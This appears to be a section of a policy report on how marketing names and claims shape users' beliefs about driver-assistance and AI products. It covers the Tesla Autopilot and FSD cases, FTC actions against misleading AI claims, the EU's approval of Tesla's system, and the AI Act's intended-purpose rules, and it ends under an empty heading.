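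Forty-eight percent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. About 6% thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with about 3% for the others. Among a million drivers, 6% would be 60,000 people.

The survey also found that most participants underestimated Super Cruise, though this attracted much less attention. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for driving with the hands off the wheel, on certain mapped motorways, yet at least two thirds of participants didn't think this would be safe. A name can therefore lead people to underestimate a system as well as overestimate it. Here the mistake is harmless, since a driver who keeps hold of the wheel loses only some convenience.

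One weakness of the survey is that Autopilot was far more famous than the other names. Participants may have been recalling news reports, or videos of people driving with no hands, rather than reacting to the word, and the survey can't separate the two. This may not matter much to a regulator, because the name brings the associations to mind either way. But it does affect the remedy, because a new name would do less to correct the belief if the videos created it.

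In 2020 the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity founded by the US motoring association AAA, introduced 90 people to the same Level 2 system, calling it "AutonoDrive" for some and "DriveAssist" for others. The AutonoDrive group expected the system to do more and was more likely to think a driver could do other things while using it. Both names were invented, so fame can't explain the difference.

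But the researchers varied the description as well as the name. The introduction to AutonoDrive emphasised the system's capabilities and convenience, while the introduction to DriveAssist emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. The experiment shows that the name and description together change beliefs about identical technology, but not how much of the change came from the name. Varying both is reasonably realistic, since names and descriptions usually support each other in real marketing, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence for an order that changes only the name.

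In a survey published in 2022, IIHS asked about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems, among other things, whether they were comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving. Regular users might be expected to judge a system by their experience with it rather than by its name.

| System | Users comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|
| Super Cruise | 53% |
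| Autopilot | 42% |
| ProPilot Assist | 12% |

These figures are evidence against the idea that the name is the main problem. Super Cruise had the highest share, although its name had suggested much less to the public in 2019. ProPilot Assist had by far the lowest, although its name contains the word "pilot". Fortune (2020) reports that AAA had objected to a similar name, Volvo's Pilot Assist. The systems differ more obviously in how they work. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and monitors their eyes instead, and its maker advertised this heavily. The people who bought each system probably differed too, so the survey doesn't prove that design caused the gap. But it suggests that a lot of overreliance will remain if a regulator restricts names and ignores design.

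Surveys of Tesla owners have produced very different results, mostly because their questions differed. In 2016, German regulators pressed Tesla to change the name Autopilot, and the company responded by surveying its German customers. *Tesla to Germany* (Korosec, 2016) reports Tesla's claim that 98% of them understood the system's function and limits. Five years later, the research firm J.D. Power tested whether people understood what an autonomous car can do. According to Streetsblog California (2021), 37% of drivers answered correctly but only 32% of Tesla owners did, and people who said they knew a lot about the subject did worse.

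Both figures could be right, because an owner may know that Autopilot needs supervision and still give the wrong definition of an autonomous car. Only the German survey included a question about the product the owners were using, but Tesla had commissioned that survey to answer a regulator, and people usually know the correct answer to such a question. Neither survey shows whether drivers watch the road. Nobody seems to have tested the names of driver-assistance systems with all three kinds of study that the FDA uses for drugs.

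The evidence supports the judge's conclusion that "Autopilot" encourages some people to expect too much of the system, but it doesn't show that removing the word makes many drivers more careful. Tesla has changed its branding in several markets, including China in 2025 and Europe in 2026. Researchers could compare drivers' beliefs before and after such changes, but only if they had measured those beliefs beforehand.

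### Why the buyers' lawsuit ran into trouble

Tesla's customers have also sued, but have found mistaken beliefs harder to prove than the DMV did. Their main case in California concerns Tesla's October 2016 claim that all its new cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving. Tesla has since changed the hardware several times. CPM Legal's *Court Certifies Damages and Injunctive Relief Classes Against Tesla*, an account by the buyers' lawyers, adds that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, later admitted that customers who had bought FSD might need an upgrade.

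In a class action, many people sue together because the main questions in their cases have the same answers. The buyers therefore had to show that they had all been exposed to the hardware claim. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin accepted that they had. She reasoned that Tesla is the main source of information about its own cars and sells the packages through its website (quoted in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025). She inferred that almost everyone who spent thousands of dollars on a package would have read the description there.

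The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out her order on October 16, 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla’s Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the three judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. The court did not decide whether Tesla's claim was false, and the original case continues. The buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

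The DMV didn't have this problem because it had to show only that the advertising was misleading, not who had read it. Buyers might also find it easier to sue as a group over a product's name than over a sentence on a website, because everyone who paid for Full Self-Driving Capability presumably saw the name. A new *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in June, challenges the names as well as the hardware claim, so a court may eventually consider this question.

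Chatbot users would face a much harder version of the exposure problem than Tesla buyers, who at least had access to the same web page. If a chatbot tells one person that it has called the police and tells another that it can't, they have no common statement to sue over, and each would have to rely on a record of their own conversation.

People injured in a crash can sue Tesla individually. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a Miami jury hearing the resulting lawsuit found Tesla one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

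McGee told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much, which makes this one of the few cases with direct testimony about a driver's belief. The jury considered Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, and its award doesn't show how much the name mattered, so Electrek goes too far in treating the verdict as proof that drivers were misled. McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed, and the jury assigned him most of the blame.

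### The same approach to AI software

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law across the United States, uses a test much like California's. The agency considers whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and whether it is important enough to affect their choices. The FTC can act on what an advertisement implies as well as what it states, so it could in principle treat an AI product's name as California treated "Full Self-Driving".

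The FTC's case against DoNotPay came close to this. The company advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal output. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, to notify past subscribers about the limits of the service, and to stop comparing it with a professional unless it had evidence. Like "Autopilot", "robot lawyer" describes a product in terms of something people already trust. The FTC didn't have to measure how much subscribers trusted the service, because the company had no evidence for the comparison.

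Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing found that it was right only 53% of the time on general text, when a coin toss would be right about half the time. The complaint attributed this partly to the developers having trained the tool on academic writing. A teacher who believed the advertisement and used the tool on blog posts would have had a perception gap of 45 points. As with general-purpose AI, the error came from assuming that a tool that performs well on one kind of material will perform well on another.

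In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. After an investigation, the attorney general concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the settlement involved no fine.

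Even if reviewers found no severe errors, they would have to read about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. They would also have to agree on what counts as severe. If a summary left out an allergy, a company might call it an omission and not count it as a hallucination. A doctor who saw the advertised rate would have little reason to know this, and might stop checking summaries for errors that the rate excludes.

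If Pieces keeps advertising its accuracy figures, the settlement requires it to explain what they mean and how it calculates them. It must also tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses and misuses of its products. This gives hospitals some idea of when not to rely on the software, which goes further than correcting a false number.

All three companies were vulnerable because each had made a claim that investigators could check against the evidence. An accurate claim, such as OpenAI's bar exam score, would be harder to challenge. The FTC could argue that publishing the score implied that the model could do reliable legal research, but it would need to show that reasonable readers took it that way, which would probably require a survey. Even the Pieces settlement doesn't require the company to check whether doctors understand its explanations.

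## Europe's approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system

California ruled on Tesla's product names years after the company began using them. European regulators have been arguing about the name Full Self-Driving (FSD) before Tesla can offer the system across the European Union. They have also argued about how closely the car should monitor its driver and whether it should help the driver speed. The member states may vote on December 15, 2026, and the outcome is uncertain.

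### What European approval requires

Type-approval is the European procedure in which a public authority examines a type of vehicle, or one of its systems, before the maker may sell it. Approval covers every vehicle built to that design, and one country's approval is normally valid throughout the EU. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components. A European authority can demand changes before granting approval, whereas US regulators check cars only after carmakers have certified them.

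The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) set out the main rules for systems like Tesla's in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation notes that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less over time, until some confuse it with full automation.

Some of the requirements concern what drivers believe. The maker must explain the system's capabilities and limits in language a non-technical reader can understand. Its documentation and educational materials must not mislead customers about what the system can do or how automated it is. Messages in the car must encourage drivers to understand the system's abilities and their own responsibilities.

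UNECE concedes that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers will read and understand these materials. Unlike the FDA with nonprescription drug labels, it doesn't ask makers to find out whether people do, so an accurate video that nobody watches could meet the requirement. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* describes a consumer rating that gives credit for clear information about a system's limits, but there too, experts judge the information rather than ordinary drivers.

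The regulation is weaker on product names. Its introduction advises against marketing terms that national authorities have deemed misleading, but this advice has no effect until an authority objects to a term. The binding ban on misleading descriptions covers documentation and educational materials, and it is unclear whether a name alone would violate it.

The rules on behaviour are much more precise. The car has to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and, mainly by tracking the eyes, whether the driver is watching the road. The original version of the regulation sets these deadlines for a driver who looks away at more than 10 km/h:

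| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Warn the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Give a stronger warning, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control |
| 18 seconds | Start bringing itself to a safe stop |

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 140 metres before the first deadline and 500 metres before the last. If a driver's inattention triggers more than one such stop, the system must stay off until the next trip.

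Tesla's system doesn't meet all of the existing rules, so it needs the exemption for new technology in Article 39 of the EU's 2018 type-approval law. The manufacturer must explain why the technology is incompatible with the rules and provide test results proving that it is at least as safe and as clean as they require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, while the European Commission seeks the member states' agreement to an EU-wide one. Other countries may recognise the provisional approval in the meantime.

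### The Dutch approval

RDW, the first European authority to approve Full Self-Driving, granted the provisional approval on April 10, 2026, after more than a year and a half of testing. The same day, it contradicted the system's name by announcing that a vehicle with the system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible.

Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains how the system departs from existing rules. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel on ordinary roads, whereas earlier approvals allowed this only on motorways. When the speed limit is unclear, the car can adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic. The system also needed some exemptions because Tesla's software works as a single unit, while the rules are written for separate functions.

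Drivers could also set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, which would allow 120 km/h in an 80 km/h zone. Regulation 171 forbids letting drivers set such a default excess.

RDW stated that using the system correctly contributes positively to road safety. Even if this is true, the system's overall effect on safety is uncertain, because many people may use it incorrectly. Suppose correct use reduced crashes by 20% and inattentive use tripled them. The benefit would disappear if drivers were inattentive for just over 9% of the distance driven with the system.

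After questions in the Dutch parliament, RDW gave more detail in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It had compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Teslas that did not, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. It had also done more than 1,000 test runs of its own. RDW did not publish the underlying data, explaining that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it.

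These tests are probably much better evidence about the car than about its future drivers. Customers couldn't use the system in Europe before the approval, and in Finland only Tesla's own drivers had test permits. Professional test drivers know that the system makes mistakes and are paid to watch for them, so they may behave very differently from customers who subscribe because they find driving tedious.

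RDW reported in June that customers had driven nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system a total of about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval without any "relevant incidents", a term it did not define. That is only about 600 kilometres per car. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so we would expect about 0.1 deaths over this distance if the system made no difference. The absence of a death is therefore very weak evidence of safety, and overreliance that takes months to develop would hardly have had time to appear.

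RDW's description of the system also became more cautious. In April, it called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems because of its strict driver monitoring. In the later explanation, it called the system at least as safe as the others, which is all that Article 39 requires. RDW also required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

### Recognition and objections

Lithuania was the first to recognise the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia, according to *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a nonprofit that campaigns for safer roads. Belgium and Denmark followed on June 10, although ETSC (2026) notes that a Danish motoring association had found a serious error in the system's behaviour.

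Other regulators were more doubtful, partly because of the name. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) quotes a January email in which a Swedish investigator, Hans Nordin, asked whether the name "risks giving consumers a misleading impression". Norway takes part in the process but has no vote. Its road authority planned to ask what was being done to prevent confusion with a self-driving system, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Norway Update* (2026).

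Sweden objected mainly to speeding. *Sweden asks EU to reject Tesla FSD over speeding issues* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that Sweden's representative would vote in favour only if Tesla removed the speeding function. France raised concerns about speed and driver monitoring and at first said it would oppose the system in its existing form. Germany also pressed for changes.

According to Traficom, Tesla gave two reasons for the speed function. It said drivers need some flexibility when the car misreads the limit and would otherwise travel too slowly, and that a car that kept strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic where everyone else was speeding. The first reason is better, but neither seems to require a standing permission to go 50% faster. A driver can correct a misreading when it happens.

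The Finnish agency was also worried about how quickly drivers could take over. They have to move their hands to a wheel that may already be turning, while still watching the traffic. The system reacts faster than a person in some situations, so the driver has to anticipate its mistakes, sometimes before the car gives any warning. This is difficult for a driver who has only seen the system do well, especially if that driver believes the car drives itself.

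Traficom thought the system often made safer decisions than a human driver and could prevent accidents caused by human error. But it said people would get these benefits only if they understood how the system worked and used it properly. Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving cars ahead of EU vote* (2026) reports that Finland approved the system in November.

### The European Transport Safety Council's case

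ETSC has made the most detailed argument against rapid approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (April 2026), it asked RDW how it had assessed overreliance, overconfidence and foreseeable misuse over days, weeks and months of use. It also asked how hands-free driving affects reaction times, and what the car would do if the driver was holding a phone.

In June, ETSC (2026) wrote to transport ministers with four objections. No public evidence showed that the system improved safety beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU cars must already have. US authorities were investigating the American version for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras had poor visibility. Nobody had shown that monitoring would control overreliance in ordinary use. And Europe had no independent body like the US National Transportation Safety Board to investigate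 crashes across the continent.

The third objection is closest to user misperception. ETSC argued that drivers become less attentive as a system appears more capable, and cited the US board's conclusion in March that overreliance on driver assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes. The same concern applies to chatbots that are nearly always right. But a better system also gives inattentive drivers fewer mistakes to miss, so it isn't necessarily more dangerous. The net effect depends on how quickly attention falls compared with the error rate, which neither ETSC nor RDW has measured.

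RDW responds that the European software differs from the American version and that the two are not comparable. This makes the US investigations weaker evidence about the system's errors, but it matters less for overreliance, which depends on how people respond to a car that usually drives well. RDW's main defence is that the car continuously checks the driver's eyes and whether their hands are available. RDW also told officials it would contact other countries' authorities about incidents there, which falls short of an independent investigation.

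Tesla did not respond when Reuters asked about the regulators' emails. Its owner's manual warns that the car may suddenly make unexpected manoeuvres or mistakes, but the company has also promoted the system in ways that could weaken such warnings. A letter published by Senator Markey's office argues that Tesla used misleading and incomplete statistics to present FSD as far safer than human driving, and that these claims may affect how people use it. Drivers who have read that the car drives more safely than they do have a reason to pay less attention, whatever the system is called.

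### What Tesla changed

In October, Tesla began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that the American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla had also kept that name in California after the state's ruling. European regulators got a clearer name without a trial, probably because Tesla needed their votes.

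The company also changed the software. Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, lists most of the changes, which fall into three groups.

| Target | Change |
|---|---|
| What drivers believe | The name no longer contains "self-driving" |
| What drivers do | Earlier warnings for inattention; hands on the wheel above 130 km/h |
| What the system can do | Maximum excess over the speed limit cut from 50% to 10%; setting returns to zero at each start |

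The new name is the easiest change to introduce but the hardest to evaluate. It describes the system accurately, and surveys of other names give some reason to think it will lower expectations. But as in California, existing owners may keep their old beliefs, and Dutch owners had used the system under its old name for about six months. RDW could compare their expectations with those of people who subscribed after October, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

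Earlier warnings can make a driver look up even if the driver still believes the car doesn't need watching, and frequent reminders may eventually correct that belief. But UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road, so a daydreaming driver who looks straight ahead could get no warning.

The cap on the system's speed works even if the driver is overconfident and inattentive. In a 50 km/h zone, it lowers the highest setting from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car has 2.25 times as much energy at 75 km/h as at 50 km/h, and 1.21 times as much at 55 km/h. The driver can still exceed the cap, but only by deliberately pressing the accelerator.

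Even the new setting is hard to reconcile with Regulation 171, which allows no default excess. Resetting the excess to zero at each start may help, since the driver must then choose it again for every trip. The new setting still does not meet Sweden's demand that Tesla remove the function.

Of the three groups, the limit on speed has the most predictable effect and the new name the least. The name still matters, because regulators can't remove every hazard through design when the main safeguard is a driver who knows the system makes mistakes. Before the system was approved, Traficom also wanted users to have more information about how to use it.

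### The vote

On December 4, French transport minister Philippe Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour. According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla’s Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), France also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads and respond promptly to drivers' feedback. France had said in September it would run its own tests.

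Approval needs yes votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Jakobi counts twelve countries, including Italy, that have recognised the Dutch approval, though recognition doesn't oblige them to vote yes. If all twelve did, along with France and the Netherlands, Tesla would still need at least one more country. It would also have to meet the population threshold, which is why large countries such as Germany matter.

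Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee held no vote at two earlier meetings and that the Commission moved the next meeting from December 1 to December 15. A few days before France's announcement, Jakobi said the Commission had written in a letter that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary.

A rejection would end the existing national approvals after six months. Approval would have effects beyond Tesla, because the Commission would have to adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could use the exemption's terms, including whatever the regulators had decided about monitoring and speed. But their products would have different names, and drivers might expect different things of them.

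The UN rules are changing as well. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* describes an update that lets cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. Tesla's system is more permissive than the updated rules, so the case for its exemption would still depend heavily on its driver-monitoring camera.

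### Whether driver monitoring works

Monitoring has become stricter. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, explains that the older European rules required systems to check only whether the driver was holding the wheel. A driver could let go for a minute before the system switched off, long enough to travel two kilometres at 120 km/h. Some drivers also fooled the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel.

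Mütze, who works for ETSC, still thinks the newer deadlines are too long. He cites research in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Regulation 171 allows five seconds before the first warning, while EU rules for distraction warnings in ordinary cars allow 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. It is odd to give more time to drivers using a system known to encourage distraction.

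Two studies he describes support the concern about longer use. In one, drivers experienced with assistance systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted when using them as when driving manually. In the other, people became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they had used a system. Some drivers may switch on assistance because they already want to use their phone, so the first study's comparison probably exaggerates the effect. That motive less easily explains the change over time in the second study.

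The best-known attempt to fix the problem after sale was Tesla's recall of Autopilot in December 2023. It covered nearly every car Tesla had sold in the United States, about two million. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed but sent out a software update with more prominent warnings, extra checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspensions for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

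When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role, and it observed that the name suggested that drivers were not in control. Safety regulators rarely acknowledge the perception gap so directly, but NHTSA did so about nine years after Tesla released Autopilot to customers.

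NHTSA immediately opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked. It knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, and its own tests had raised concerns. Drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse that part. The 20 crashes show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but determining whether it helped would require comparing crashes per mile before and after it.

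A 2024 study by IIHS, the insurers' research group, followed 14 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles and received 3,858 attention warnings. The drivers usually responded within a few seconds, and over time they let fewer warnings escalate. But they also spent more time looking away or doing other things around the time of the warnings. They had apparently learned when they needed to touch the wheel.

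Fourteen drivers are too few for a reliable estimate, and their cars used an older system that mainly checked the steering wheel. Warnings from a camera-based system are harder to clear with a quick nudge of the wheel. Still, the study shows why fewer serious warnings don't prove that drivers have become more attentive. Regulators need an independent measure of attention, such as video of where drivers look between warnings.

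European regulators could get better evidence without much extra work. Regulation 171 requires makers to report how often the car stops because a driver ignored every warning, but not how often it gives a first warning, which is much more common. RDW could add first warnings to Tesla's monthly reports and compare each driver's first month with their sixth. Tesla could also randomly assign slightly different warning times, all stricter than the legal limit, and measure which keep drivers' eyes on the road.

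### Rules on words in China and the United Kingdom

Other governments have restricted misleading terms without waiting for a maker to request an exemption. In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise driver assistance as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". It acted weeks after a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance crashed on a motorway, killing three people. The ministry also tightened control over software updates to such systems.

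A list of forbidden terms is easy to enforce, and carmakers know in advance which terms to avoid. But it can't prevent every misleading impression. A company could call its system "driver assistance" and still show a driver asleep at the wheel in its ads.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government reserve certain words and symbols for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence to use them when marketing other vehicles. A second offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The government consulted on the reserved terms in 2025 and planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

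The second offence comes closer to regulating beliefs, and would cover the case of the sleeping driver even if every word in the advertisement was accurate. A prosecutor would have to show that the advertisement was likely to confuse drivers, but not that the confusion had caused a crash. The obvious way to show likely confusion would be to show drivers the advertisement and ask whether they think they could sleep at the wheel.

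## The EU AI Act: intended purpose and duties to inform users

European regulators could demand changes from Tesla because it needed their approval, but a company can release a general chatbot in the EU without such approval. The company's duties come mainly from the AI Act, a 2024 law, and depend largely on what it says the chatbot is for.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires certain notices about chatbots and AI-made content. It imposes almost no rules on most other systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which companies build their systems on.

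A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first covers products such as lifts and toys, and their safety components, if existing EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second covers systems that their makers intend for uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing. The maker, or "provider", must manage the system's risks, document how it works and enter it in a public database. For most Annex III uses, providers assess their own compliance, so even a high-risk system usually goes on sale without an authority's approval.

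Both routes depend on intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). EU law defines it in much the same way for medical devices.

The same software can therefore be high-risk in one setting but not in another. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, gives the example of a system that grades students, which is high-risk at a university but not in a language-learning app that leads to no qualification, even if it makes the same mistakes in both.

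The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a hospital might rank nurses with a tool that was sold for ranking applicants for warehouse jobs. If the company that sold the tool could have foreseen this use, its instructions must cover the risks.

Overreliance only partly fits this definition. If the instructions require recruiters to read every rejected application, a recruiter who doesn't is breaking a condition of use in a way the company could easily have foreseen. Without that requirement, a recruiter who trusts every score may be using the tool as intended. The distinction matters less than it might because the instructions for a high-risk system must cover known and foreseeable risks in both cases.

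Foreseeable misuse doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. If hiring is not part of a chatbot's intended purpose, the provider has no high-risk duties even if thousands of managers use it to choose staff. For general-purpose AI, whether these duties apply therefore depends mostly on which uses count as intended.

### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The European Commission proposed an answer on 19 May 2026 in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But national authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

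Paragraph 12 covers systems with many purposes. If a provider's materials present a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. This applies in particular where the system is capable of those uses and people can be expected to try them.

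A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough to avoid this. Forbidding a high-risk use doesn't help if the provider's examples or overall presentation promote it. The provider has to describe any limits clearly and concretely, and all its materials have to be consistent.

The draft is stricter than the European rule for medical devices, which mostly does not apply to a company that claims no medical purpose. Under the draft, a company that advertises a product for everything and mentions no limits would have to meet the high-risk requirements.

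Commentators differ on how far the rule goes. Jones Day reads it as covering foreseeable high-risk uses that the provider hasn't excluded. Smith (2026) takes the broader view stated in his title, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, and notes that the draft upsets some people's assumptions about general-purpose assistants. The wording slightly favours Smith, because "in particular" normally introduces the clearest cases without ruling out others. The difference may be small in practice, since people will foreseeably try a capable assistant on most tasks that involve text.

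### An assistant that screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells a general assistant as "help with any task". One of its advertisements shows a manager uploading 200 CVs and asking for the ten best candidates. The company's terms of service forbid using the assistant for hiring.

Under the draft, the advertisement takes precedence over the terms. The company has promoted hiring as a use, so hiring is part of the intended purpose. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and it doesn't matter that the manager makes the final choice. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Act Update* that the draft covers software that scores CVs for suitability even when a human recruiter decides.

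The Act exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that only do preparatory work, and the company could try to claim this exemption. Wilson Sonsini gives the example of a tool that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. Choosing the ten best candidates goes well beyond that. The exemption also doesn't cover any system that profiles people, and ranking applicants on their personal histories almost certainly counts as profiling, so the assistant is high-risk.

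The result changes if the company changes what it publishes:

| What the company publishes | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| An advertisement shows CV ranking, but the terms forbid it | High-risk |
| All materials offer "help with any task" and set no limits | High-risk |
| An advertisement shows the assistant organising CVs, and all materials exclude ranking and other high-risk uses | Probably not high-risk |
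| All materials clearly exclude hiring and other high-risk uses | Not high-risk |

In the last case, an employer might use the assistant to rank applicants anyway. The employer could then take on the provider's duties, because Article 25 of the Act transfers them to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A restaurant owner who pasted in some CVs could take on these duties, probably without knowing it. The applicants would face the same software, but the person responsible for it would be much less able to test it.

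A technical barrier, such as making the assistant refuse to rank candidates, would protect the applicants better. It would also make hiring a less feasible use, which the draft treats as relevant. But paragraph 12 is mostly about how the provider describes the system, so a company may gain more legal protection from consistent documents than from a refusal that works nine times in ten.

The test also doesn't depend on whether managers overestimate the assistant. An authority would decide which uses the advertisement promotes without having to ask managers what they expected, much as the California judge did with Tesla's marketing. The assistant would be high-risk whether its choices were right 95% or 55% of the time.

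### Arguments about the draft

The Commission extended the consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Jones Day had encouraged companies to tell the Commission where its interpretation might create legal uncertainty or unintended burdens, and paragraph 12 is open to both objections.

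The legal objection is that the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and a company that offers "help with any task" hasn't specified marking exams. The Court of Justice gave great weight to the manufacturer's intention in the 2012 medical device case. Article 25 also refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until someone changes their purpose, which suggests that lawmakers didn't expect general assistants to be high-risk by default. Such systems could still exist under the draft if their providers excluded every high-risk use.

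The practical objection is that the rule could produce a lot of text while improving safety very little. A provider that excluded nothing would have to meet the requirements for each listed use, from marking exams to assessing credit, and state how accurate its system is at each. Most providers would probably exclude all the listed uses instead. They could easily copy the same paragraph into every document, and few users will read it. Cautious providers may also exclude harmless tasks near the boundary. Simon and colleagues note that even generating job descriptions can count as recruitment under the draft.

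But without paragraph 12, a company that openly sells a hiring tool would have to meet the high-risk requirements, while one that sells a tool for everything would not. That would reward vagueness, much as US device law may discourage companies from building a dedicated health service. The draft also stops companies from advertising a use that their terms forbid, which is valuable because people are much more likely to see the advertisements than the terms. The Commission could keep this part of the paragraph even if it dropped the part about companies that set no limits, which is harder to defend.

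### Who must receive what information

The amended Act's main duties to inform people about AI systems are in *Article 13*, *Article 14*, Article 50 and *Article 53*. Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the AI Act's dates in July 2026. It delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for uses listed in Annex III and by a year for regulated products, mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would assess systems. The dates below follow the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

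| Duty | Recipient | Is this the end user? | What the information concerns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13: instructions | Organisations and professionals using a high-risk system | Sometimes | Mostly how well it works | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (products) |
| Article 14: oversight | People who oversee a high-risk system | Often, at work | How well it works, and the risk of overreliance | Same dates |
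| Article 50: chatbot notice | People who talk to an AI system | Yes | What it is | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50: hidden marks | Detection software | No | What the content is | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| Article 50: visible labels | People who see or read certain AI-made content | No, the audience | What the content is | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 53: model documentation | Firms building on a general-purpose model | No | Mostly what it is | 2 August 2025 |

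The Act entitles someone using a chatbot at home to be told that it is an AI system, but not how often it is wrong. Information about performance goes mainly to organisations and their staff.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers often update AI assistants, so it will matter a lot whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

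### Instructions and oversight for high-risk systems

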